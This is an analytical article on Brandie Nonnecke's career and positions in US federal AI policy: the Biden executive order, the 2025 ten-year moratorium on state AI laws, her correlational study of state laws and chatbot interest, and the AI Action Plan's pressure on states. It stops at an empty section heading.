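# Brandie Nonnecke on US federal AI policy and the preemption of state AI laws

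## Nonnecke's work and the federal AI policy of 2023 to early 2025

Brandie Nonnecke is a technology policy researcher. She founded the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now senior policy director of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group that works mainly on artificial intelligence. Much of her recent work relates to preemption, the power of federal law to override conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted AI laws, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. Supporters of preemption call these state laws a patchwork and want Congress to replace or remove them.

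Nonnecke joined that dispute late, after more than a decade at Berkeley. She made few comments on federal AI policy during those years.

### Career and posts

Nonnecke started out in graphic design. Vo, who profiled her for the University of California in early 2024, traces her change of direction to her student years at Iowa State. While building a website for a rural development centre that worked in Uganda's Kamuli District, Nonnecke noticed that farmers without easy access to electricity owned mobile phones and paid to charge them in town. She earned a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University in 2013, with an emphasis on telecommunications policy, and then took a postdoctoral position at Berkeley with CITRIS, an information technology institute spanning four University of California campuses. One of her first projects there, the California Report Card of 2014, let residents grade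 the state government and comment on the platform itself. She later told Vo that her team had been building a recommender system without realising it, and that the experience drew her towards the governance of social media.

In late 2018 CITRIS made her the first director of its new Policy Lab, which recruits researchers to help draft bills and brief legislators in Sacramento and Washington. While directing the lab, she was also an associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy, where she ran the Tech Policy Initiative. Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke* also lists her as faculty co-director of the law school's Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. In October 2021, a working group she co-chaired gave the University of California its recommendations on using AI.

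Most of her public interventions in these years concerned online platforms. CITRIS's January 2023 news listings include a brief she co-signed in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about Section 230, the statute that gives websites some immunity for what their users post. A policy brief she co-wrote on AI risk management standards followed in October 2023.

Nonnecke's positions changed quickly in 2025, and they overlapped. On 4 February, CITRIS announced that she had joined the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which makes and enforces rules under the state's consumer privacy laws. Robert Rivas, speaker of the State Assembly, appointed her. In the announcement, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, she said she looked forward to working on "complex privacy issues arising from emerging technologies".

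Seven weeks later she was still running the Policy Lab. CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report*, posted on 26 March, lists her among the initial reviewers of a draft report on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A working group had written the draft for California. It made recommendations on evidence-based policymaking, balancing transparency against security risks, and how much regulation the field needs. Nonnecke reviewed the draft but did not write it, so its recommendations can't be taken as her own views.

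The American Library Association's *Brandie Nonnecke, PhD* (2025), a speaker's biography for a talk on 28 June, introduces her as ARI's senior director of policy. She therefore probably moved to ARI between late March and late June 2025, but no exact date has turned up. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) still recorded her as a sitting board member at its meeting of 26 September. According to UC Law SF (2026), the agency announced the appointment of her successor, the civil liberties lawyer Nicole Ozer, on 12 January 2026.

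For at least three months, Nonnecke sat on the board of a state regulator while working for a group that lobbies Congress on AI. Both positions gave her reasons to care whether the federal government can override state rules.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Carson is its president. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* describes the group as bipartisan and says that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Its donors include Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and the two founders. Its ten stated principles include maintaining America's lead, building "regulatory muscle" and avoiding regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator.

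ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may make lobbying its main activity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *3rd Quarter* (2024) lobbying report lists $230,000 in expenses for three months of lobbying the House and Senate on AI governance and appropriations. Nonnecke had not yet joined ARI. The group later lobbied on H.R. 1, the 2025 budget bill, as Legis1 notes. The original version of that bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. By June 2026 ARI also had a political action committee, ARI PAC (2026), which filed a report with federal election regulators that month.

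None of this makes her analysis wrong, but it does affect how to read it. A university researcher who finds that state AI laws do no harm can publish the opposite finding the following year with few consequences. By contrast, a policy director at ARI writes for an employer that has a position on the bill in question and some say in which questions get studied and which results get published. It is therefore sensible to check her evidence directly and to distinguish her statements from those of ARI and Carson. She has signed few pieces at the group. Her staff page, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brandie Nonnecke*, lists three: one on state AI laws and the adoption of AI tools, one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and one on court cases over harm to children.

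### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

Suppose a state requires any company that runs a chatbot to tell users they are talking to a machine, and to repeat the notice every hour. Congress then passes a law that requires the notice once, at the start of a conversation.

If the federal law is a floor, it sets a national minimum and states may go further. The hourly rule survives, and companies in every other state must now give at least the opening notice. If the federal law is a ceiling, states may not require more than Congress did, and the hourly rule is void. The federal duty can be worded identically in both versions, with only the clause on what states may add being different.

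In this debate, a moratorium is a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years. It need not come with any federal rule. In the example, the company could stop giving the hourly notice without replacing it for the length of the ban, unless an older, more general law applied. Hung (2026) draws the same distinction from a city's position. Portland had passed an ordinance restricting a technology locally, and Hung asks what happens to such a law when a federal statute not only displaces conflicting rules but also bars local rulemaking for a decade.

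A person can consistently oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, accept a federal ceiling on one narrow subject and want a federal floor on everything else, so "for preemption" and "against preemption" are poor descriptions of anyone's view.

A House report presented these options to Congress before the 2025 fight over preemption began. According to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025), the report listed uniformity, clarity and lighter compliance burdens as benefits of preemption. It listed flexibility, rules suited to different populations, and experiments that inform later policy as benefits of state regulation. The report also noted that Congress can preempt some state laws and leave others standing.

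The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed past technologies and found that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. The best time for preemption seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. Differences between states have not usually been enough to bring it about. The industry must also form a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. AI meets that condition only in part. A developer sells one model in all 50 states, which favours a single rule for how companies build and test models, but the use of AI in a school district or a police department is a highly local matter. Carnegie also found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area, so a general moratorium on state AI laws would be unusual.

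### The Biden order

Federal AI policy in 2023 came from the White House. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It opens by saying that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", then gives instructions to much of the federal government.

The order's most demanding provision applied to private companies. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president call on industry for the needs of national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies developing these models had to report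 their training activities, how they protected the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains that cloud providers had reporting duties too. The order did not create a licence or give any official the power to block a release.

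The remaining requirements applied mostly to the government itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not enforce them, had to produce guidelines for safe development and red-team testing. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and follow new rules for their own use of AI.

An executive order can direct the executive branch and use powers that Congress has already granted. It cannot appropriate money or create a new regulator with its own powers, and the next president can cancel it. On the day Biden signed his AI order, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Mahoning Matters' *‘Ambitious’ plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden* that the White House could do only so much without Congress, and that finishing all the work without dedicated funding would be a stretch. Adam Thierer of the R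 Street Institute, who favours lighter regulation, worried instead that agencies might read the order as permission to regulate in ways Congress had never authorised.

Toner's doubt about the deadlines proved too pessimistic. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. That is the administration's own count, and a completed "action" could be a report or a set of guidelines. Meeting the deadlines did not fix the more important weakness, which was that the whole programme depended on who held the presidency.

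### Repeal and replacement

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden measures. The duty to report safety tests had no statute of its own, so it ended with the order. Much of the other work was harder to undo because agencies had already completed it. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the completed items would likely stay in place unless agencies tried to replace them.

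Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". As the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* explains, it directed departments and agencies to review the relevant earlier work and to suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. The president's advisers had 180 days to draw up the AI Action Plan. The order put no new duty on AI developers. From late January 2025, state law was therefore the main source of binding rules written specifically for AI companies, and preemption became a much larger question than it had been under Biden.

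### What Nonnecke said

In February 2019, two weeks after Trump signed the first executive order on AI, Nonnecke and Costas Spanos, then director of CITRIS, briefed nearly 50 congressional staffers about it in Washington. According to CITRIS, she asked Congress to keep funding bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, so that technical research on AI could proceed alongside work in the social sciences and humanities. She also said that policymakers sometimes do not understand the technology, and that the people who build it might not understand regulation.

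She was more closely involved with the Biden order. In November 2023, shortly after it was signed, she returned with several University of California researchers to brief the Senate Commerce Committee and members of Congress. The delegation also spoke to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and she joined a roundtable with the people who had drafted the order. Vo writes that she was able to give them "direct feedback on the directive" but does not report what the feedback was, and no other account of it has turned up. Nonnecke's one quoted remark is that the purpose of the trip was "to cut through the hype". She said that headlines made the outlook seem dystopian and that the group wanted to offer a more nuanced account of the real risks and benefits. Her comments could fit either approval or criticism of the order.

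Nonnecke came closest to judging federal policy in July 2024, when *MIT Technology Review* asked her about a different measure, the eight voluntary commitments for safe development that seven leading AI companies had agreed with the White House a year earlier. According to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*, she held that, without more comprehensive federal legislation, the country should demand that the companies follow through. She said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", and that it was necessary to ask whether their checks on themselves were truly rigorous.

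The remark identifies self-assessment as a problem. The Biden order reduced it only a little, because large developers had to hand over their test results but still ran the tests. The remark also shows that Nonnecke regarded voluntary promises as a stopgap for legislation a year before she worked for an advocacy group, so she cannot have got that view from her new employer. CITRIS said in its news listing that she "encourages federal enforcement" of the commitments, but that is the institute's wording and is stronger than anything it quotes from her.

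Nonnecke has no known comments on the January 2025 revocation or the replacement order. Her known statements from the Berkeley years don't take a position on whether federal AI law should override state law.

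## The 2025 moratorium proposal and Nonnecke's study of state AI laws

Preemption became an active issue in Congress in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. On 20 June, while senators were still rewriting the provision, Nonnecke published a short statistical analysis for ARI. She argued that state AI laws do not discourage people from using AI tools and may even encourage them to do so. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July. Her analysis is her only known signed contribution to the dispute, which was mostly about other issues, such as the cost to companies of following many states' rules and whether Congress would replace those rules with anything.

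### Section 43201(c)

The moratorium was one subsection of *H.R. 1*. The version passed by the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred state and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones, so legislatures could have kept passing AI laws but no state or local government could have enforced them until 2035.

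The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influenced or replaced a human decision. A landlord's tenant-screening score would probably count, even if it came from a simple statistical formula.

The bill exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws that met three conditions. First, the law's primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as licensing and zoning to speed its adoption. Second, the law could not impose requirements on AI, such as design standards, documentation or civil liability, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Third, any fee had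 to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and comparable non-AI systems.

The House committee's first draft, released on 11 May, had neither the criminal exemption nor the reference to interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and dealt with enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the whole moratorium but lost in the Rules Committee. The bill then passed the House 215 to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

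### Which state laws were at risk

ARI published its own analysis of the bill two weeks before Nonnecke's. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) rated how likely the House and Senate proposals were to void each of sixteen enacted state laws.

| Haykel's rating | Laws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 6 | Colorado's AI Act, which creates a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination; Illinois's rules on AI in hiring; California's law on disclosing training data |
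| Possible | 8 | Texas's general privacy law; New York's limits on addictive feeds for children; Tennessee's ELVIS Act against imitations of a person's voice |
| Unlikely | 2 | California's and New Hampshire's rules for AI use by their own state agencies |

Haykel chose these laws as case studies, so the proportions do not estimate how many state AI laws overall the moratorium would have preempted. Other counts were larger. LAist reported that the committee's draft would have made more than 20 California laws from the previous year unenforceable. In a letter included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, 40 state attorneys general said the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws across the country.

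Half of Haykel's ratings are "possible". It is unclear whether the social media algorithms behind New York's limits on addictive feeds fall within the bill's definitions of AI, or whether the Texas privacy law regulates AI when AI is not its main subject. The Texas law mostly concerns personal data, but it also lets people opt out of automated profiling that feeds into important decisions about them. Haykel thinks a court could treat that opt-out as regulation of an automated decision system. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gave the fullest defence of the moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). They answered that general privacy laws would survive because they apply whatever technology a company uses, and that courts tend to read unclear preemption clauses narrowly.

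Both papers may overstate what the House text exempted. They treat the clause on general laws as a separate exemption, but the bill joins its three conditions with "and", so a law would have to meet all three. An ordinary consumer protection law would fail the first, because its primary purpose is not to help AI. Its defenders would have had to argue that it did not "regulate" AI at all, which is plausible for a law against fraud but much less so for a right to opt out of profiling.

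### The Senate's changes and the vote

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes often needed to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of these bills, and a ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on federal spending. Supporters pointed out that the same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million for AI and other computer systems, but this connected the ban only weakly to the budget.

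Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the provision to make the moratorium a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which helps states extend internet access. His version of 5 June also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found on 21 June that the new version satisfied the Byrd Rule, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025).

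Senators never agreed on how much money a state would have risked. Inside Privacy says the condition applied to additional BEAD funding. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported on 30 June that Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still disagreed over whether the condition covered the whole $42.45 billion programme. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, accepted that a later draft had fixed nearly all the problems it had found on this point, but thought one phrase could still put the full sum at risk.

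Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected instead that the moratorium threatened her state's ELVIS Act, which was the first state law to protect musicians from unauthorised AI voice cloning, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the term to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. A law qualified for the exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 29 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition probably cancelled the exemption. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI imitations, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and any of them could have challenged it in court on that ground.

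Blackburn abandoned the deal during the overnight session of votes on amendments and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, and President Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side, lists among the opponents 17 Republican governors and groups from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. In addition, 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a letter publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the 99-1 vote is a poor measure of how senators felt about preemption, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal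 had failed, and Axios reported that some Republican critics objected to the risk to internet grants as well as to the loss of state rules. Supporters in Congress were trying again within months.

### The case for the moratorium

Supporters first pointed to the number of AI-related bills. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Frazier and Thierer wrote that if just two passed, one in New York and one in Illinois, a developer would face two sets of reporting requirements and regular outside audits, each with its own terms. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, which he gave to a House subcommittee that September, Thierer (2025) added that states define basic terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" differently. A company has to settle which definition applies before it can start to comply.

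These costs fall hardest on small firms. A large company has a legal department to handle fifty sets of rules, while a start-up with ten employees may have no lawyer. State rules written to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

The constitutional argument concerns interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. A developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so it tends to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Thierer counted almost 50 AI measures pending in California and more than 130 in New York, and objected that two legislatures could end up setting policy for people who never elected them. He also argued that one state's law can prevent the policy experiments usually cited in defence of state regulation. If every national company follows California's rule, another state can't find out what happens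 under a lighter one.

Thierer also argued that a confusing set of state rules would handicap American companies against China. This is the hardest of the supporters' claims to assess because it depends on how much the state laws slow development, and he gave no measurement of that in his statement.

Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave people unprotected, because laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. Congress had also preempted state law before without replacing it with new rules, as it did with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 and with limits on internet taxes in 1998. The Progressive Policy Institute argues that waiting makes a federal solution harder to reach, because legislators come under pressure to defend their own state's approach as more states pass laws.

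Some Democrats shared the worry. Jared Polis, governor of Colorado, endorsed a moratorium after signing his state's AI Act with misgivings. The governors of Connecticut and New York complained publicly about differing state rules, though Thierer does not quote either of them supporting a ban. In a paper for ARI, Haykel also accepted that federal preemption could in principle spare small companies high compliance costs and give developers consistent rules, but ARI objected to this particular bill.

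### The replies

Opponents mostly answered that the bill offered no federal rules in exchange. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the moratorium would have virtually eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) also addressed the historical precedents. The Airline Deregulation Act preempted state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services, but not state rules on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. An equivalent of Section 43201(c) would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law about aeroplanes. He knows of no preemption that broad without an elaborate accompanying federal scheme.

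Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar objection, although his company would have been among those spared the cost of state rules. In an op-ed included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he called ten years far too long for a technology moving this fast and warned of having "no national policy as a backstop". In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, the Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and the AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that Congress would use the time to write a strong law of its own.

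The patchwork argument drew separate replies. An essay in Tech Policy Press agreed that state laws formed a patchwork but denied that this was a problem, since building codes and road safety rules also differ between states. That answer works for a law on deepfakes in political advertising, but less well for rules on how a company trains a model, because a builder can follow the local code on each site while a developer sells the same model everywhere. Bullock's reply is stronger. He found that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers or deployers, so the harm was still speculative, although he acknowledged that early rules can be hard to undo.

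The California Privacy Protection Agency also objected. Nonnecke sat on its board at the time, but its executive director, Tom Kemp, signed its letters, and the position is the agency's. In *Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), sent to the House committee on 12 May, Kemp asked for what amounts to a federal floor. He had a direct interest, because voters had instructed the agency to write rules on automated decisions and the moratorium threatened those rules. Kemp and six state attorneys general signed a second letter, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), sent to Senate leaders on 23 June. They called concerns about a patchwork "overstated", citing privacy law, where nearly 20 states had passed broadly similar statutes because their legislators and regulators worked together.

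The privacy comparison is useful, but AI laws covered a much wider range of subjects, from hiring to election advertising, and had less time to converge. Supporters had a reasonable case for national rules on building the most capable models, but Section 43201(c) went far beyond that. By September, Thierer himself was proposing a narrower alternative to Congress that combined preemption with federal oversight of those models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group was still arguing for a single national rulebook in November 2026.

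### Nonnecke's analysis of 20 June 2025

No op-ed, interview or quotation by Nonnecke about the moratorium has turned up. ARI openly campaigned against it, and MacKenzie announced in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that ARI and its partners had gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks. Nonnecke's paper doesn't mention the bill or Congress, only "policymakers" weighing the risks and benefits of regulation. The paper's timing makes its purpose fairly clear, but she did not write that Congress should reject the moratorium.

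Nonnecke (2025), in *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, asked whether people in states with more AI laws show less interest in AI tools. She took the number of AI laws in effect in each state from a tracker maintained by the law firm Orrick. Companies do not publish user numbers by state, so she measured interest with Google Trends, which scores search interest from 0 to 100. The scores are based on a chatbot's share of all searches in a state, so a larger population does not raise them. The state with the largest share scores 100, and a state with half that share scores 50.

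She then calculated the correlation between the two sets of numbers for three chatbots. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In its usual form it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

where *x* is a state's number of laws, *y* is its search score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all the states. If states with more laws than average also tend to have more searches than average, the top of the fraction is positive. The result is 1 when every state lies on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when every state lies on a falling line.

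Nonnecke found correlations of 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Google's Gemini and 0.45 for Anthropic's Claude, which she called moderate and positive. States without AI laws did not have higher search interest, and their scores varied more. She concluded that state legislation "does not hinder" public interest in these tools and may help drive it.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. Nonnecke does not report the squares, but her figures give about 18% for ChatGPT, 21% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. A linear relationship with the number of laws therefore leaves roughly four-fifths of the variation in search interest between states unexplained.

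### Testing the inference

She reports no significance tests, but if her data cover all 50 states, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.63 for the ChatGPT figure, so the association is probably not due to chance. The three results are not independent, because they all use the same count of laws, and a state whose residents look up one chatbot probably has residents who look up the others.

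The larger problem is that she reports no controls for other differences between states. She lists several possible explanations: better digital infrastructure, a more active technology sector, public trust in clear rules, and more use of AI in schools and public services. Only the one about trust would mean that the laws increase interest. California, for example, has many technology workers, which could easily explain both its many AI laws and its searches. She also does not mention that causation could run the other way, with legislators acting because their constituents already use chatbots.

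Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a state's technology sector correlates at 0.65 with both its number of AI laws and its interest in ChatGPT, and that the laws have no effect on interest. Laws and searches would still correlate at about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65). If both correlations were 0.8 instead, the technology sector alone would produce a correlation of 0.64, and an observed figure of 0.42 would suggest that the laws had reduced interest. Her data can't distinguish between these cases, so they don't establish even the cautious claim that state laws do no harm. Her title's claim that the laws "may help drive" adoption needs much more evidence. Her figures do count against the simple prediction that people in heavily regulated states will visibly lose interest in AI.

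Both measurements are also rough. Search volume can miss daily users who open the ChatGPT app directly, and it can include people who search for ChatGPT after reading about a lawsuit. Nonnecke writes that academic studies support search volume as a proxy for adoption, but she does not name them. Her count gives every law equal weight, so New Hampshire's limits on its own state agencies count as much as a broad law on private companies. Colorado is one of her examples of an active state, but its AI Act had not yet taken effect, so it could hardly have increased chatbot use by protecting users.

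Consumer interest also does not bear on the main argument for the moratorium, which was about costs to developers. Nonnecke writes that her findings counter the view that regulation may suppress innovation, but she did not measure innovation. A comparison between states would also tend to miss the harm that Thierer described. If a California law makes a model more expensive to build or delays its release, users in Wyoming get the same costlier or delayed model, so the gap between the two states and her correlations would stay the same even if the effect were large.

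Both claims could be tested better. For adoption, a researcher could track actual use in each state before and after a law took effect and compare it with use in similar states that had no such law. For developers' costs, a researcher could collect data from companies on what they spend on compliance, which products they delay or withhold, and whether small firms give up more often than large ones.

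## The AI Action Plan and federal pressure on the states, July to December 2025

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, the Trump administration proposed another way to influence state AI laws, through federal money. The proposal takes up a few sentences of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July. The rest is a long list of recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure and international policy.

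Within days of the AI Action Plan's release, Nonnecke reviewed it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, her broadest known statement on federal AI policy. She endorsed six areas of the plan, though she warned about exports. She objected to two provisions, one on money for the states and one that would have the government buy only "objective" language models.

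### The six areas Nonnecke endorsed

Nonnecke began with interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. The White House proposed a research programme on it, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, because officials can't safely rely on unpredictable systems in defence. She supported the programme for the same reason.

On evaluations, she wrote that the plan would build "something akin to FDA approvals". That comparison is too strong, because a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, while the plan gives no official the power to hold back a model. It has NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish guidelines, hold meetings and develop better tests. CAISI would also test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which partly addresses her 2024 complaint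 that AI companies were setting their own tests.

She also supported faster permits for data centres, the use of federal land for them, and keeping adversaries' technology out of them. She called the permitting changes "modernizing", but the White House wanted more than that word suggests, including "streamlining or reducing" rules made under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. She did not discuss the environmental harm.

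Nonnecke's support for the plan's export policies was more qualified. She backed stricter enforcement of controls on advanced chips and the closing of loopholes. But the White House also wanted to sell allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software. She warned that these sales might include Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running trained models, and that they risked "fueling rivals' AI capabilities". The plan does not name any chip and offers the packages to countries willing to join an American alliance, so whether China benefits depends on which sales officials later approve.

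The fifth area was the workforce, from school lessons on AI to recruiting technical staff for the government. Nonnecke listed "appointing Chief AI Officers across agencies" among the plan's measures, but Biden's order had already required agencies to appoint them. The plan only makes the officers' council the main place for coordinating AI policy between agencies.

Finally, she welcomed preparations for severe risks, such as tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon. She did not mention what is probably the plan's strictest safety measure, which would require any institution receiving federal research money to get synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this rule rather than rely on institutions' own assurances.

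Nonnecke thought many of these provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. She cited no votes or statements from Democrats, but the claim has some support. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* found continuity with earlier policy on evaluating models, access to computing and AI in science, although many provisions lacked timelines, responsible agencies or funding. The consensus does not cover the whole plan. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. Nonnecke did not mention this, though she had co-written a brief on AI risk management standards less than two years earlier.

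### Federal money and state laws

Nonnecke's first objection was that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, could limit AI-related funding because of a state's regulatory climate. She called this "a dangerous precedent" and argued that funding would depend on the "perceived ideological alignment of state policy" instead of technical merit or need. States with stronger protections on transparency, safety or civil rights could lose funding as a result.

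The plan's wording is narrower than Nonnecke's summary, which left out two limits. OMB would work with agencies that run discretionary AI programmes, and those agencies would limit funding if a state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The White House also said the federal government should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much.

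If a state forbids insurers to use AI when deciding whether to approve a treatment, a federal agency's grant to test that kind of tool would achieve little there, so the agency would have an ordinary reason to spend the money elsewhere. That reason would not apply to a grant for training data centre electricians in the same state.

Her worry is still reasonable, because "may hinder" is an easy standard to meet and the plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent". The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted the lack of specifics and thought the clause could apply to both Colorado's AI Act and rules for particular industries, such as limits on AI in insurers' approval decisions. An official who disliked a state's law could probably find some way it hindered a grant. Her point about ideology has less support in the text, since the clause on states concerns burdens on innovation.

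She also did not mention a second source of pressure on the states. The White House asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act of 1934. If the FCC finds that they do, that could lead to preemption without a new vote in Congress.

The administration argued that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal, and that burdensome state rules waste federal money. In September, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a fuller case to Congress against differing state rules. Governments also commonly attach conditions to funding. The plan does this in its rule on synthetic DNA, and Nonnecke's objection does not apply to that rule because screening directly concerns the research being funded.

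### "Objective" language models

Her second objection was to the plan's proposal that the government contract only with frontier developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Nonnecke feared that vague or politically charged wording could suppress valid ethical safeguards, or exclude developers because of how someone interpreted "ideology". She also saw a benefit, because developers would have to disclose more about their models.

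The words on disclosure that she put in quotation marks are not in the plan. They closely match an executive order Trump signed the same day, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it Trump complained that one major model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

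The order sets two principles for any language model an agency buys. The model must be truthful when a user asks for facts, and must acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

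That requirement is fairly mild, but Nonnecke's complaint about vague wording also applies to the order, which bans "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and gives no other example. If an agency allows time to fix a breach and then ends the contract over it, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

Nonnecke wrote that "a lot depends" on implementation. OMB issued its guidance on 11 December. Kraus (2025) explains in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* that agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's design and testing, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. For some uses, agencies may also request system prompts, bias evaluations and details of any changes made to comply with state or foreign rules. The guidance therefore provides for the disclosure Nonnecke had welcomed. It is harder to check whether officials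 are excluding developers on political grounds, as she feared, because that depends on decisions about individual contracts.

### The defence bill and the December order

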